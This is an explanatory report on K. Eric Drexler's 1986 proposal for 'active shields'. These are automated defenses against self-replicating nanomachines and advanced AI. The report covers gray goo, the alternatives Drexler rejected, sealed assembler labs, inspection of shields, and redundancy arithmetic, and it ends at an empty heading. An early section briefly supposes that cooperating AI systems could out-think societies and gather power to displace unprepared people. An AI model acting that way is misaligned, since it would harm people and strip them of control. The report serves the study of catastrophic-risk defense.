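# Active shields: Drexler's proposal for automated defense against dangerous replicators and AI

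## What did Drexler propose, and what danger was it meant to meet?

An active shield is an automated defense that detects dangerous machines and fights them, somewhat as white blood cells fight germs. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the idea in *Engines of Creation*, a popular 1986 book about machines that would build things atom by atom. Drexler expected such machines to be able to copy themselves, and he feared that some would escape control or that a tyranny would use them. He argued that nobody could safely stop the research that led to them, so whoever was ahead should use the lead to build defenses. The argument fills chapters 11 and 12, which Drexler reissued in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006) with the Soviet Union still described as the rival.

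### Assemblers, replicators and gray goo

The book's central device is the assembler, a molecular machine that builds objects by placing atoms or molecules under program control. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reproduce a description of one in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. It is a box supporting a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape and sends mechanical signals that move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material, and chemical reactions bond each piece where the arm puts it. An assembler with the right program and supplies would be a replicator, which is any machine or organism that makes copies of itself.

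Assemblers of this kind remain hypothetical. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley dismissed them as impossible in a 2003 published exchange, and Drexler replies that Smalley refuted only the runaway "nanobots" of popular fiction. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council took a middle position. It concluded that the performance of such systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and recommended experiments as the next step. In a conversation written up by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler said that he held *Engines of Creation* to a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book.

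In chapter 11 Drexler assumes that assemblers will work and asks what could go wrong. He begins with accidents. All living things build themselves with the same kit of DNA, RNA and ribosomes. Assemblers could do everything that kit does and more, so replicators built with them might outcompete organisms. "Plants" with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Unlike real bacteria, which have rigid walls and no mouths and so can feed only in a film of water carrying dissolved food, these could work dry and attack solids. People in the field already called this the gray goo problem. The replicators need not be gray or gooey, but the name emphasized that they could win an evolutionary contest without being valuable.

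Drexler's second danger is advanced AI, and he reasons about it in the same way. AI systems working together could out-think whole societies and, depending on their goals, might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people who had not prepared.

The remaining danger is that a government could abuse the technology, even if no machine ran out of control. A state with assemblers could copy its existing weapons in better materials, in vast numbers, within days. It could also design new weapons before the first assembler worked, so that they were ready to build, a practice Drexler calls design-ahead. At home it could fill the environment with miniature surveillance devices and use AI systems to listen to everyone. Totalitarian states have killed millions, but they have also needed workers. A state with replicating assemblers and capable robots would not need them, and Drexler thinks it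 might then dispose of its people. He concludes that no oppressive state can be allowed to take the lead in developing these technologies.

Drexler later changed his mind about part of this. In the letter that opens the 2006 edition, he writes that tiny self-replicating machines are needlessly complex and inefficient, and that factories of desktop size or larger could do the same work. If so, accidental gray goo becomes much less likely, because nobody has to build anything like it to get the benefits. Using factories instead does little to prevent deliberate misuse. A malicious group could still build a free-living replicator, and a desktop factory would suit an oppressive state well. Even in 1986, Drexler thought accidents were the easier problem.

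### The alternatives to shields

Because the dangers are so large, Drexler opens chapter 12 by considering four ways to stop the research. Individuals could refuse to do it, but others would continue. Citizens could lobby for a ban in their own country or alliance, but this would work only where the people hold power, so even at its most successful it would give the lead to a more repressive state.

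Drexler compares such a local ban to unilateral disarmament, but argues that the usual case for disarmament fails here. A country without nuclear weapons can still resist one that has them, because a bomb cannot occupy territory or govern people. Replicators and AI systems could do both, even against "a nation of Gandhis". He also objects that campaigns for local bans use up activists' energy and alienate researchers who share their worries.

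Drexler considers a verified worldwide ban more promising but thinks it would probably fail too, for two reasons. First, negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. Nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, so a treaty can be specific about what it forbids. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, military or economic benefits. Second, negotiators would have no way to check compliance, because unlike reactors and missiles, which are large, replicators are microscopic and software is intangible. Drexler says that in the long run the breakthrough might come from a hacker in a basement.

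That leaves suppression by force, which would mean conquering and occupying hostile nuclear powers. Even occupying only their research laboratories would take roughly as much coercion as conquest. The victor would then have to suppress its own research and watch the whole world forever. If its attention lapsed, threats would emerge in secret, and nobody would have been free to work openly on defenses.

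The opposite course is to race ahead alone and in secret. Drexler doubts that the democracies could keep the work secret, because it would involve too many people for too many years. Soviet analysts would learn of it, fear a decisive weapon, and perhaps advise an attack while one was still possible.

Drexler's claim that a major program would be bound to leak seems to conflict with his case against a global ban, where he says that no one could be sure what some laboratory was about to achieve. Both can be true if closed societies keep secrets better than open ones, or if the work starts out large and conspicuous and only later becomes cheap enough to do in a basement. In the second case, though, inspection might work for quite a while, and a ban could delay development even if it could not last. Drexler wants "selective, intelligently targeted delay", but he does not consider a temporary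 treaty as a way to get it.

Drexler argues that a balance of power fails because of speed. During the Cold War, a country could lag by several years in some technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with fast replicators or advanced AI, a lag of one day could be fatal.

Drexler is most sympathetic to joint development with the Soviet bloc. In arms control, each side tries to hinder the other, and the talks depend on words that both have reason to twist. Engineers on a joint project share a goal and a language of mathematics and diagrams, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already flown a joint space mission in the mid-1970s. Verifying an arms treaty in this field would also require each side to inspect the other's laboratories so closely that the two might as well cooperate. But cooperation alone would only keep the two sides balanced, which wouldn't make them safe,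 just as two gunmen with weapons drawn are evenly matched but whoever shoots first still wins. A pact between the two blocs also wouldn't address threats from other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

Drexler arrives at active shields by elimination. He argues that they answer these problems and that "no one has yet suggested a plausible alternative to them". The lack of alternatives is a reason to investigate shields, but it isn't evidence that they would work. Drexler argues for that separately, largely from the example of immune systems.

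Drexler still draws on the strategies he rejected. He argues that the democracies, which he believed were ahead in software and biotechnology, should stay far enough ahead to proceed with caution, since people who think they are losing a race may panic. They should run the work through institutions as open as the mission allows, respect other governments' control of their own territory, and invite the Soviets to take part. Even if the Soviets refused the terms, the offer would reassure them somewhat about the builders' intentions.

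### Buying time

Shields against replicators would themselves be built by assemblers, so nobody could build them until dangerous replicators were already possible. They would also be much harder to design than replicators, just as an immune system is far more complicated than a bacterium. Drexler therefore expects a period when the threat exists without a defense against it. In chapter 11 he sets out what the "leading force", his name for whichever organization or alliance first develops assemblers, should do during that period.

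It would begin by isolating its replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. Drexler regards this as fairly easy, because simple replicators have no intelligence and no drive to escape. Better still, the designers could make replicators that cannot live outside. They could add a counter that limits the number of copies, or make the replicators depend on a synthetic "vitamin" or on strange conditions found only in the laboratory.

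The designers could also keep replicators from evolving. Each replicator would carry several copies of its instructions, compare them, repair any mutation, and shut down long before serious damage built up. Drexler illustrates redundancy with a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables the bridge would last about ten years, and with ten it would probably last more than ten million years. The calculation assumes that the cables fail independently, and he warns that a dozen spare parts are useless if they share a fatal design error. He also compares replicators to ordinary computer programs, in which mutations usually break the program rather than change it slightly, leaving selection nothing to work on.

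Drexler worries more about assemblers being stolen than about them escaping, because a thief is an intelligent opponent. He proposes making theft less worthwhile by distributing limited assemblers, which would safely provide most of what unlimited ones can do. A limited assembler would make only what its designers had programmed it to make, such as houses, computers or toothbrushes, and would either not copy itself or do so a fixed number of times. Reprogramming it would require special tools that only assemblers can build. Cheap goods for everyone would ease the moral pressure to release unlimited assemblers and give rivals less reason to develop their own.

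Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that they could program freely. For them Drexler designed the sealed assembler laboratory, a computer accessory the size of a thumb. The workspace inside is no wider than a human hair, which leaves room for millions of assemblers. Around it he puts concentric layers:

- sensors next to the workspace, and a small composite shell among the layers that enclose it;
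- a peppercorn-sized shell of metal and oxidizer, laced with igniters;
- thermal insulation and a thick shell of diamond composite;
- more sensors on the outside.

If anything punctures either set of sensors, the metal and oxidizer burn in a fraction of a second. The fire heats the contents enough to melt any substance, and the diamond shell holds in the pressure. Wires have to cross these layers, and a replicator might eat its way out along one. Drexler would make the wires from the most conductive material there is, so that anything that replaced a segment would raise the resistance and set off the alarm.

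The user would see a simulated robot arm on a screen and steer it with a joystick, while a computer in the base moved a real arm to match. Only information would come out. People could try anything inside, including voracious replicators, and a public review would then decide which designs limited assemblers could make outside. *Unbounding the Future*, a later book that Drexler co-wrote, describes a more closely supervised version, in which a researcher in Texas runs experiments over a network in a laboratory in Maine. The laboratory's operators answer to regulators for keeping everything but information inside.

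The information that leaves a sealed laboratory could itself be dangerous. In a note to chapter 11, Drexler concedes that people might use sealed laboratories to develop machines that can make assemblers, including machines that someone could build without already having an assembler. Users could then take what they learned and make assemblers outside the laboratory. The public review would not prevent this, because it governs only what limited assemblers may make.

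The last of the delaying tactics is to hide how the first assemblers were built. Drexler expected the earliest ones to come from engineered proteins that would soon be obsolete, so the leading force could lock up or destroy those designs without slowing its own work. Different teams would have built different parts, and no one would know the whole, much as no single person knew how to reach the Moon. He calls this a stopgap because others would eventually build assemblers too. Only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could prevent that, and he thought such policing would be about as dangerous as the threat it was meant to stop.

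### How to develop a shield

Sooner or later, everyone would therefore have to live in a world with untrustworthy replicators. Drexler calls walls a brittle defense, because a single breach could mean disaster and no fixed wall will hold against large-scale, organized malice. At this point in chapter 11 he introduces the active shield, made of nanomachines that would fight "dangerous replicators of all sorts".

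Unlike a bridge, which has to withstand weather and clumsy users, a shield has to withstand whatever an intelligent enemy can design, and no engineer can list those attacks beforehand. Drexler proposes running both sides of a small-scale arms race in sealed laboratories of various sizes. He took the model from Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist whose program EURISKO had evolved winning fleets for a naval war game. Engineers, hackers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems would enter threats or defenses, constrained only by the starting conditions, the laws of nature and the laboratory walls. With each round, both sides would face stronger opposition. The aim is to find the minimum a defense needs to win reliably. He thinks cheap goods made by assemblers would leave people plenty of time for a game this important.

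The contests have two limits as evidence. They can only test attacks that some entrant has thought of, which is presumably why Drexler wants so many kinds of entrant, including machines. They also take place in chambers the width of a hair, which cannot reproduce the search for a few replicators somewhere in an ocean or a forest that a shield for the Earth would have to make. Most of the evidence on that search would have to come from Drexler's next stage, trials of promising shields in Earthlike environments in space, which he describes in a single sentence. His goal is also limited to a system that can protect human life and the biosphere from the worst that "a fistful of loose replicators" could do.

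### Two definitions and the debate of 1983

Drexler defines the active shield in two different ways. In chapter 11 it is an automated defense that can fight dangerous replicators, as opposed to a fixed wall. In chapter 12 it is any automated or semiautomated system "designed to protect without threatening". The second definition drops the replicators and adds a political condition, that the system be of no use for attack. A swarm that hunted down every rogue replicator would meet the first definition but fail the second if its owner could also use it to attack a neighbor.

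The political condition comes from a debate about nuclear missiles. On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make these missiles "impotent and obsolete", and his officials indicated that weapons in space were a major option. Physics Today's *Directed energy weapons* (1983) estimated that practical beam weapons were at least a decade away. The speech intensified a dispute that had already lasted several years among advocates of space travel. Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, writes that by 1983 weapons in space had become the most divisive issue in their movement. The dispute also divided the L5 Society, which promoted settlements in space and had covered the issue in its magazine on and off since 1976. Some members wanted the society to endorse a space-based missile defense at its convention in April 1984, and the board avoided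 a split by taking no position.

Drexler recalled in *Have We Changed Our Goals?* (1983) that he had belonged to that circle from its beginning in 1975. In July 1983, four months after Reagan's speech, the society's magazine, *L5 News*, published his article "Can Space Weapons Serve Peace?" The notes to chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation 2.0* cite it at the point where he writes that people naturally picture human hands aiming a weapon. So he was writing about weapons and peace in space three years before the book appeared, though the note doesn't show whether he already used the term "active shield".

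Others were looking for a missile defense that would not threaten the other side. Michaud mentions Kenneth Largman, who from 1980 promoted coordinated American and Soviet beam defenses, and Richard Ullman of Princeton, who suggested after Reagan's speech that the United Nations should operate them. Drexler also cites Ullman, but he wanted to build the restraint into the machine, so that it would fire only at a mass launch of missiles and take no daily commands from any general.

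## Can defenders keep ahead of dangerous replicators?

At the end of chapter 11, Drexler argues that a shield could work, even though nobody can yet describe the threats or the defenses in any detail. His argument has four premises:

1. Defense has held before. Cells use antibodies and DNA-cutting enzymes against viruses, bodies use white blood cells against bacteria, and societies use police against criminals and armies against invaders. After a billion years of conflict, molecular machines still hold off molecular replicators.
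2. Defenders have advantages that don't depend on the technology. They fight on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies.
3. The leading force can stop its rivals from catching up. Attackers would then have only what they could gather in secret, inside territory that the shield already protects.
4. Automated design systems could work a million times faster than human engineers. If the leading force used them for one year, it could base its shields on "a million years' worth of engineering advance".

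The precedents and the home-ground advantages show at most that defense is possible, not that it is reliable. Drexler admits that failures "have been common too". A species survives when an immune system fails and an infection kills one animal, and a city survives when its police fail to stop a burglary. But a shield for the Earth would have only one biosphere to protect, and by Drexler's own account a single speck of replicators could destroy all life.

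The precedents also leave out nuclear weapons. Drexler concedes in a note that hydrogen bombs could vaporize any of the defenders he lists, but says that no one has seen an advantage in using them because of the prospect of retaliation. That is deterrence rather than defense, and it would not prevent an accident or stop an attacker who stayed anonymous or didn't care about dying.

The comparison with immune systems came up again in August 1997 on a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, thought active shields feasible but unlikely to be perfect. He pointed out that immunity uses a lot of energy and that animals evolved sex partly to improve it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if someone designed the parasites instead of leaving them to evolve. An evolved germ usually needs its hosts to live long enough to pass it on,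 but a designer who wants to kill everything has no reason to build in that restraint. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, allowed that designed defenses might cancel out the difference. He also asked whether complicated organisms could survive at all against new kinds of chemistry, which nobody in the exchange could answer.

So the conclusion depends on the lead and the fast design systems. Drexler admits that if several powers had assemblers and kept arming, it would be hard to say who would win. He avoids the question by assuming that the leading force will use its temporary military advantage to prevent such a race. If the lead is too short for that, the defenders' home ground and stockpiles would still help against a small group working in secret, but they wouldn't decide a contest with another state that had assemblers.

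The speed-up matters only while one side has it and the other doesn't. At a million times human speed, a day of design work is worth about 2,700 years. A rival that got the same software a day later would be 2,700 years behind, which could be decisive if the leader acted at once. After a year, though, both sides would have done about a million years of work, and the gap would be less than 0.3 percent. Drexler hopes that this much design work would come close enough to the limits of what can be built to yield a shield against every physically possible threat. If both sides reached those limits, the outcome would depend on whether the best possible defense beats the best possible attack, which can't be inferred from the example of immune systems.

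It is also unclear how the leading force would hold its rivals back. In chapter 12 Drexler rejects military suppression as too dangerous and wants the democracies to respect other governments' control of their own territory. The leading force would find it hard to stop every other country from building assemblers without violating that control.

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland doubted that anyone would get such a lead. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, his draft for a 1997 conference, argues that the cost of developing assemblers rises steeply the earlier a country wants them. Even a huge national program would therefore put a country only a few years ahead of those that couldn't afford one. During those years the leader would have to decide whether to impose a world order on rivals whose nuclear weapons still deterred it, and Gubrud thought that democratic politicians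 would probably not dare to. He expected several countries to develop the technology at about the same time, which Drexler's argument assumes won't happen.

### The cost of an hour's delay

How good a shield has to be depends partly on how fast replicators multiply. In chapter 4 Drexler estimates this speed from the number of atoms in a replicator. Several assembler arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer contain fewer than 150 million atoms in total, and he assumes a billion to be safe. Since a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, he assumes that the replicator places a million atoms a second. It then copies itself in a thousand seconds, or a little under 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take in good conditions.

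If every copy keeps copying itself, the number of replicators doubles every 1,000 seconds. A defense that responds an hour (3.6 doublings) late faces about twelve times as many replicators. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one replicator has become more than 68 billion, the figure Drexler gives.

A stockpile of defenders makes up for only a limited delay. If each defender can destroy one replicator, a million defenders could deal with the descendants of a single replicator for about 20 doublings, or five and a half hours. A billion would extend that by less than three hours. If the defenders multiply too, at the same rate as the replicators, an hour's delay leaves them outnumbered twelve to one for as long as both sides keep growing. In either case, detecting an outbreak early helps much more than keeping a larger stockpile.

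These figures are for a replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, which Drexler notes would soon run out. A replicator outdoors would probably multiply more slowly, because it would have to break down whatever it found and spread to reach more. Defenders would have to find it before they could act against it.

### The period of vulnerability

Drexler grants the main objection to shields in chapter 11, where he writes that dangerous replicators will be "far simpler to design than systems that can thwart them". A replicator only has to survive and copy itself, while a shield has to reach every place a replicator can, so it needs much of the same toughness and mobility. It also has to tell replicators from everything it must leave alone, even when an enemy disguises them. Whoever can build a shield has probably already solved most of the attacker's problem, which suggests that the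 threat will come first even if both are very difficult to build.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) tentatively ranked sudden disasters that could end intelligent life on Earth, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than an active shield, so he expected a "period of vulnerability" in which someone would have to keep the technology out of the wrong hands. That could be hard, for the same reasons Drexler gave for doubting a worldwide ban. Bostrom's judgment of the relative difficulty of attack and defense is much like Drexler's, and he gives no separate argument for it.

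Bostrom also worries about an arms race between states. Even if a shield came first and could stop terrorists or a suicidal regime, it might do little about such a race. He distinguishes arms race instability, where each side does best by building more weapons whatever the other does, from crisis instability, where each side does best by striking first. He cites Gubrud's paper for the claim that nanotechnology would make both worse than nuclear weapons did.

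Gubrud argues that factories that can copy themselves would let a country multiply its arsenal quickly and at little cost, so a country that held back would forgo a very large increase in strength. Its rivals would know this and fear starting late. As the arsenals grew, forces would face each other at close range at sea and in space, where whoever fired first would have the advantage. New weapons might also threaten older nuclear forces, making governments less sure that they could retaliate. Gubrud therefore thinks the technology could undermine the deterrence that Drexler's note about hydrogen bombs relies on.

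Germ-like replicators play little part in Gubrud's argument. He considered a self-copying "genocide germ" that kills people with certain DNA and found it a poor weapon. It would endanger its makers, would probably be easy to defend against, and would be useless against an enemy whose military ran without people. He expected a real war to be extremely fast and destructive, and thought clever devices would be irrelevant if the enemy could "simply blow you up". So he was fairly optimistic about the kind of defense chapter 11 describes, but he didn't think it would keep the peace between states.

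### Could anyone design a shield?

Other critics doubted that a shield was possible at all. One was Dan Offutt of Philips Laboratories, who posted his argument to an internet discussion group on nanotechnology. Offutt (1989), in *Swamping AI-based design with computational complexity*, argued that even very fast design systems would fail, because the computation some problems require grows much faster than computing power can. His example was the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He wrote that solving it for a million randomly chosen cities would occupy an unimaginable number of supercomputers for more than a trillion years. He considered designing an artificial immune system clearly more complex, and concluded that a millionfold speed-up would make no difference.

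The group's moderator, who signed himself JoSH, replied that Offutt had shown only that nobody could find the optimal shield. The same reasoning would rule out chess programs, which play well without playing perfectly. The reply seems right, and it also applies to Offutt's own example, because finding a nearly shortest route is far easier than proving which route is shortest. But the moderator also conceded that designing shields would come with "no absolute guarantees of success", which falls well short of a shield against every physically possible threat. Unlike a chess program that loses a game, a shield that fails might not get another chance.

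Offutt made another argument, which the moderator did not address. Designers could save computing time by using knowledge of how replicators affect the human body, but nobody has this knowledge. Getting it would require infecting people with harmful replicators for many years, which would be unacceptable. He recommended working on fixed barriers and sterilization instead. The missing knowledge is a more serious problem for the premise about fast design. A computer that thinks a million times faster than an engineer can't make an infection or an ecosystem develop any faster, and it can't simulate them without that knowledge. Drexler's contests in sealed laboratories would supply some of the data, at a very small scale. An attacker needs less data than a defender because one working method is enough.

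The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that active shields might cope with malfunctioning assemblers, but that "military red goo", meaning replicators made as weapons, would win every time. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Major Technologies*, quotes him as calling the shields "a pipe dream". Sandberg replied that he and a colleague, Henrik Öhrström, were analyzing the question and finding it much trickier than an earlier debate on the mailing list had suggested. He said that effective red goo and effective immune systems were both hard to build. Neither man gave calculations, so the exchange settles little. If Sandberg was right, the period of vulnerability might start later than people feared, but his point gives no reason to think it would be short.

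### Heat as an alarm

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas calculated how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere, a process he named global ecophagy. The answer depends on how fast they can spread, which chemical elements they need, how much living things resist them and how much heat they produce. Rearranging molecules takes energy, which Freitas assumed to be about 100 megajoules per kilogram of material, and nearly all of it becomes heat.

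The total amount of heat is then fixed by the mass of the biosphere, and replicators that work faster must release it faster. Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. He chose 4°C as roughly the level at which climate scientists would notice at once. To finish in three days, which is closer to the "matter of days" in chapter 11, replicators would have to release heat about 200 times as fast. They therefore could not be both fast and inconspicuous, and Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would detect every case he examined early enough for defenders to respond.

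However, the planet's average temperature would be a poor alarm for a fast outbreak. At Drexler's rate of copying, replicators three hours from finishing would have consumed less than a thousandth of the biosphere and released less than a thousandth of the total heat. Real outbreaks would slow as the replicators ran short of food nearby, but monitors would still need to look for local hot spots instead of waiting for the climate to change. The result also depends on the energy assumption, since a design that needed only a tenth as much energy could finish in two months with the same warming.

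The calculation is about replicators that eat everything, but an attacker may want to do much less. Killing people or destroying a staple crop would involve a tiny fraction of the biosphere's mass and produce correspondingly little heat. Bostrom mentions poisoning as another way for replicators to destroy the biosphere, and a small mass of poison can do great harm. Freitas's heat alarm would also be useful only if somebody had already built a defense to stop the outbreak. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that he thought effective countermeasures feasible but expected them to take significant effort to develop and deploy.

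### From accidents to weapons

By the 1990s Drexler and his colleagues were much less worried about accidents. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which he co-wrote, explains why in the chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*. A car that foraged for fuel in the forest would be harder to design than one that runs on gasoline, would cost more and would break down more often. A replicator that foraged would have the same drawbacks, so an industrial one would float in a tank of special chemicals and be helpless outside it. Accidents can make a machine crash, but they don't give it complex new abilities. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle adds that bacteria must make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds themselves, an ability that would only waste time and energy in a factory that supplies the parts.

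The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, listed five things gray goo would have to do in one tiny package: move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its complete blueprints and a computer to read them, digest random chemicals, and build copies of itself. The parts of a desktop factory only build, and they stop working when someone unplugs them. The center concluded that using such factories posed no risk of creating gray goo by accident. A determined group could still build it on purpose, and the center worried about blackmail and irresponsible hobbyists like those who release computer viruses.

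The remaining danger is deliberate attack. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* calls abuse "the chief danger of nanotechnology" and warns that a country could go from a working prototype of a weapon to mass production in days. Its answer to whether we can somehow keep the peace is "an apprehensive maybe". It is less concerned about terrorists, because nanotechnology would be harder to use than nerve gas and no terrorist had yet made a credible threat with nerve gas. Four years later, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway. The chapter also expects abuse to become visible before it becomes devastating, since people fighting for a cause use letter bombs before car bombs. That may not hold for a self-replicating weapon, because a small first attack can grow into a large one.

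Drexler went further in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes. They wrote that free-living replicators would be very difficult to build and that there was little incentive to try. In their view, other weapons would be easier to make and more likely to attract money, so people should treat the danger mainly as a matter of military competition and arms control.

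This change alters the case for shields. If nobody builds replicators that can live outdoors, there is no need for a shield against accidents. If a small group builds one deliberately, a shield would still serve the purpose described in chapter 11, which is to defend against an attacker with few resources. But a state with desktop factories could make enormous numbers of ordinary weapons that don't need to replicate, and a shield that recognized and destroyed replicators would be no use against them.

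The change also makes one alternative to shields more attractive. In chapter 12 Drexler had argued that a worldwide ban would fail partly because negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on free-living replicators in nonbiological hardware, and in 2004 Phoenix and Drexler wrote that governments "can and should" prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* supports such a ban, along with closer monitoring and defenses placed in advance. It compares the arrangement to fire protection, which ranges from extinguishers and sprinklers to fleets of air tankers. Such a ban has a fairly clear line, and factories could do useful work without crossing it. Inspectors would still have to find hidden microscopic machines, and the defenses would be meant for any they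 missed.

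## Could anyone trust an active shield?

A defense able to find and destroy replicators anywhere on Earth would itself be dangerous. People living with one would need to know who controls it, whether it will work as designed, and whether it might attack things it should protect. Drexler says most about control. In a note to chapter 12, he writes that "the essence of an active shield lies in what it cannot do", meaning that it cannot serve as a weapon. If the design guarantees this, it matters much less who owns the shield.

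### The missile shield

Drexler's example is a defense against nuclear missiles. An ordinary defense in space alarms the other side, because anything that can shoot down missiles can probably also destroy the other side's defenses, or blockade space to stop them from being built. Drexler imagines a system that would detect a launch of perhaps a thousand missiles, judge whether it looked like a first strike, and if so try to destroy them. It would ignore smaller launches, so its owner couldn't use it for a blockade. It could also be made unable to tell the two sides apart, so that it would fire on its builder's missiles as readily as on the enemy's. It would operate without daily orders from generals. Drexler compares it to a sea or a mountain range, which gives the countries on both sides some protection from each other.

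He doesn't expect such a shield to make nuclear attack harmless. In another note he compares calling a shield worthless because it stops only half of each side's missiles to calling a treaty worthless because it only halves both arsenals. Still, the rule about massed launches leaves a gap, since an attacker could fire a few missiles at a time. And even if the shield treated both sides alike, a country that kept nearly all its warheads on missiles would lose more than one that also had bombers.

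The rule is even harder to apply to replicators. A shield against them can't wait for a massed attack, because at the rate Drexler assumes, an hour's delay multiplies their number by twelve. It would have to act against a handful of suspicious machines, possibly inside another country's laboratory. And if a rival tried to build its own shield from similar machines, the first shield might well destroy them as dangerous replicators, which is the same kind of blockade that the missile shield was supposed to rule out.

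### What inspectors could learn

Rivals would want proof of a shield's limits, while its builders would want to keep their technology secret. Drexler thinks both could get what they want, because there are four levels of knowledge about a device, each more or less independent of the ones after it:

1. what it cannot do;
2. what it can do;
3. what it is;
4. how to make it.

His example is a plastic box. A quick look would convince most people that it can't fly or shoot bullets. A demonstration would show that it works as a cordless telephone, and tracing the circuits would give a good idea of what it is and where its limits lie. The inspector might still have no idea how to make the parts. Drexler concludes that partners in a shield project would mainly need to share the first two levels, with some of the third and none of the fourth. If the democracies built the shield alone, they could let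 other countries inspect key designs, components and production steps. If several countries built it together, each group could work on separate components so that none learned enough to build a similar system by itself.

The telephone is an easy case because it has no physical means of flying or shooting. A missile shield's lasers and homing projectiles could hit satellites as well as missiles, and only the program that decides when to fire prevents this. Inspectors would therefore need to understand the program in detail, which belongs to Drexler's third level, and to confirm that the machines in orbit were running the version they had read.

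The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the online book *Gaming the Future*, points out that rivals normally have to guess what the other side will decide. If the builders of an active shield opened its design and construction to inspection, rivals could see what it is able to decide.

But that would be true only until someone changed the program. A later version could direct the same lasers at anything in orbit. The builders could prevent this by making the program permanent, but then nobody could correct it when an enemy found a flaw, and a shield against replicators has to keep up with intelligent enemies. Or they could build the hardware to accept a new program only after several rival governments had approved it, but a government planning an attack could then veto updates to keep the shield out of date.

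At best, inspection can show that a shield with updatable software won't become a weapon unless certain people agree to it. Everyone else then has to trust those people and the lock that requires their agreement. Drexler wants the institutions in charge to have "great built-in inertia" about their objectives, so that even opponents could have some confidence in them. But this assurance still depends on how people behave, so it is much weaker than having a machine that can't be used for attack.

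### Cables and layers of defense

A harmless shield would be of little use if it failed. Drexler expects redundancy to make shields reliable. He gives the example of a bridge that needs five cables to stand, which would last about ten years with six cables and over ten million years with ten. According to a note in the web edition of *Engines of Creation*, a reader found a problem with the math.

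The following recalculation is this report's own. Suppose that each cable has a one-in-365 chance of breaking on any given day, that the cables fail independently, and that every repair takes exactly 24 hours. With six cables, the chance that one breaks on a given day is about 6/365, and the chance that one of the other five breaks during the repair is about 5/365. Multiplying these chances gives about one collapse every 4,400 days, or 12 years, so Drexler's first figure is about right.

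With ten cables, the bridge falls when five are already broken and one of the remaining five breaks. There are 252 ways to choose the first five, so the daily chance of collapse is about 252 × 5/365⁶, or one collapse in roughly five billion years. Drexler's figure of "over ten million" years is correct, but it understates the time by a factor of about 500.

The result depends almost entirely on the cables failing independently. If an event that cuts every cable, such as an earthquake, happens once a century on average, the bridge will last about a century at most, however many cables it has. A shield could fail in the same way if an enemy found a flaw that all the defenders share, and a competent enemy would look for one.

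Drexler's remedy is design diversity. He argues that engineers who needed reliable transport between two islands would build two well-separated bridges of different designs, then add a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports. He also cites work at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which several programmers worked on the same problem independently and their programs voted on the answer. Voting helps with mistakes that only one programmer makes, but it helps less if they all misunderstand the problem in the same way, or if an enemy can study every program before attacking.

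Recent work on computer security uses similar arithmetic. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers what would happen if AI let attackers make enormous numbers of attempts, each different from the others. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past every layer of defense. The chance that at least one succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where p is the chance that a single defense fails, n is the number of defenses and N is the number of attempts. A given attempt gets past all n defenses with probability pⁿ. When that probability and L are both small, the number of attempts the defenses can withstand at a given level of risk is about L/pⁿ, which grows exponentially with n.

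Lohn's main result is that a few more defenses, or slightly better ones, can make up for an exponential increase in independent attacks. In one of his examples, each defense fails 43 percent of the time, and ten of them keep the risk from five attacks down to about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 27 defenses would hold the risk from five million attacks to about the same level.

Lohn's model is about computer networks, and applying it to replicators takes some care. He notes that worms and other copied attacks usually all fail or all succeed, because a defense that stops one copy stops the rest. Similarly, a billion identical replicators would count as a single attack, which helps the defender. But identical defenders would also count as a single defense, however many there were, so a shield would need many different kinds of defender, each able to stop an attack that had got past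 the others.

Attackers who learn from their failures do much better. In the extreme case Lohn considers, each defense stops the attacker's first attempt, but the attacker can then beat it every time. Getting through takes only two attempts per defense, so 27 defenses would fall after 54 attempts. The defender's best hope is to catch the attacker along the way. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected and each defense takes an average of 20 attempts to break, 15 defenses keep the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through below 5 percent.

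That calculation assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, and that the defender repairs every broken layer after catching an attacker. A network administrator can make repairs by resetting passwords and patching software, but the operators of a shield would have to replace defenders spread through oceans and soil, possibly while replicators were multiplying. A 5 percent chance of failure might be tolerable for a company, but it is very high when failure could destroy the biosphere.

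### Attacks on the wrong target

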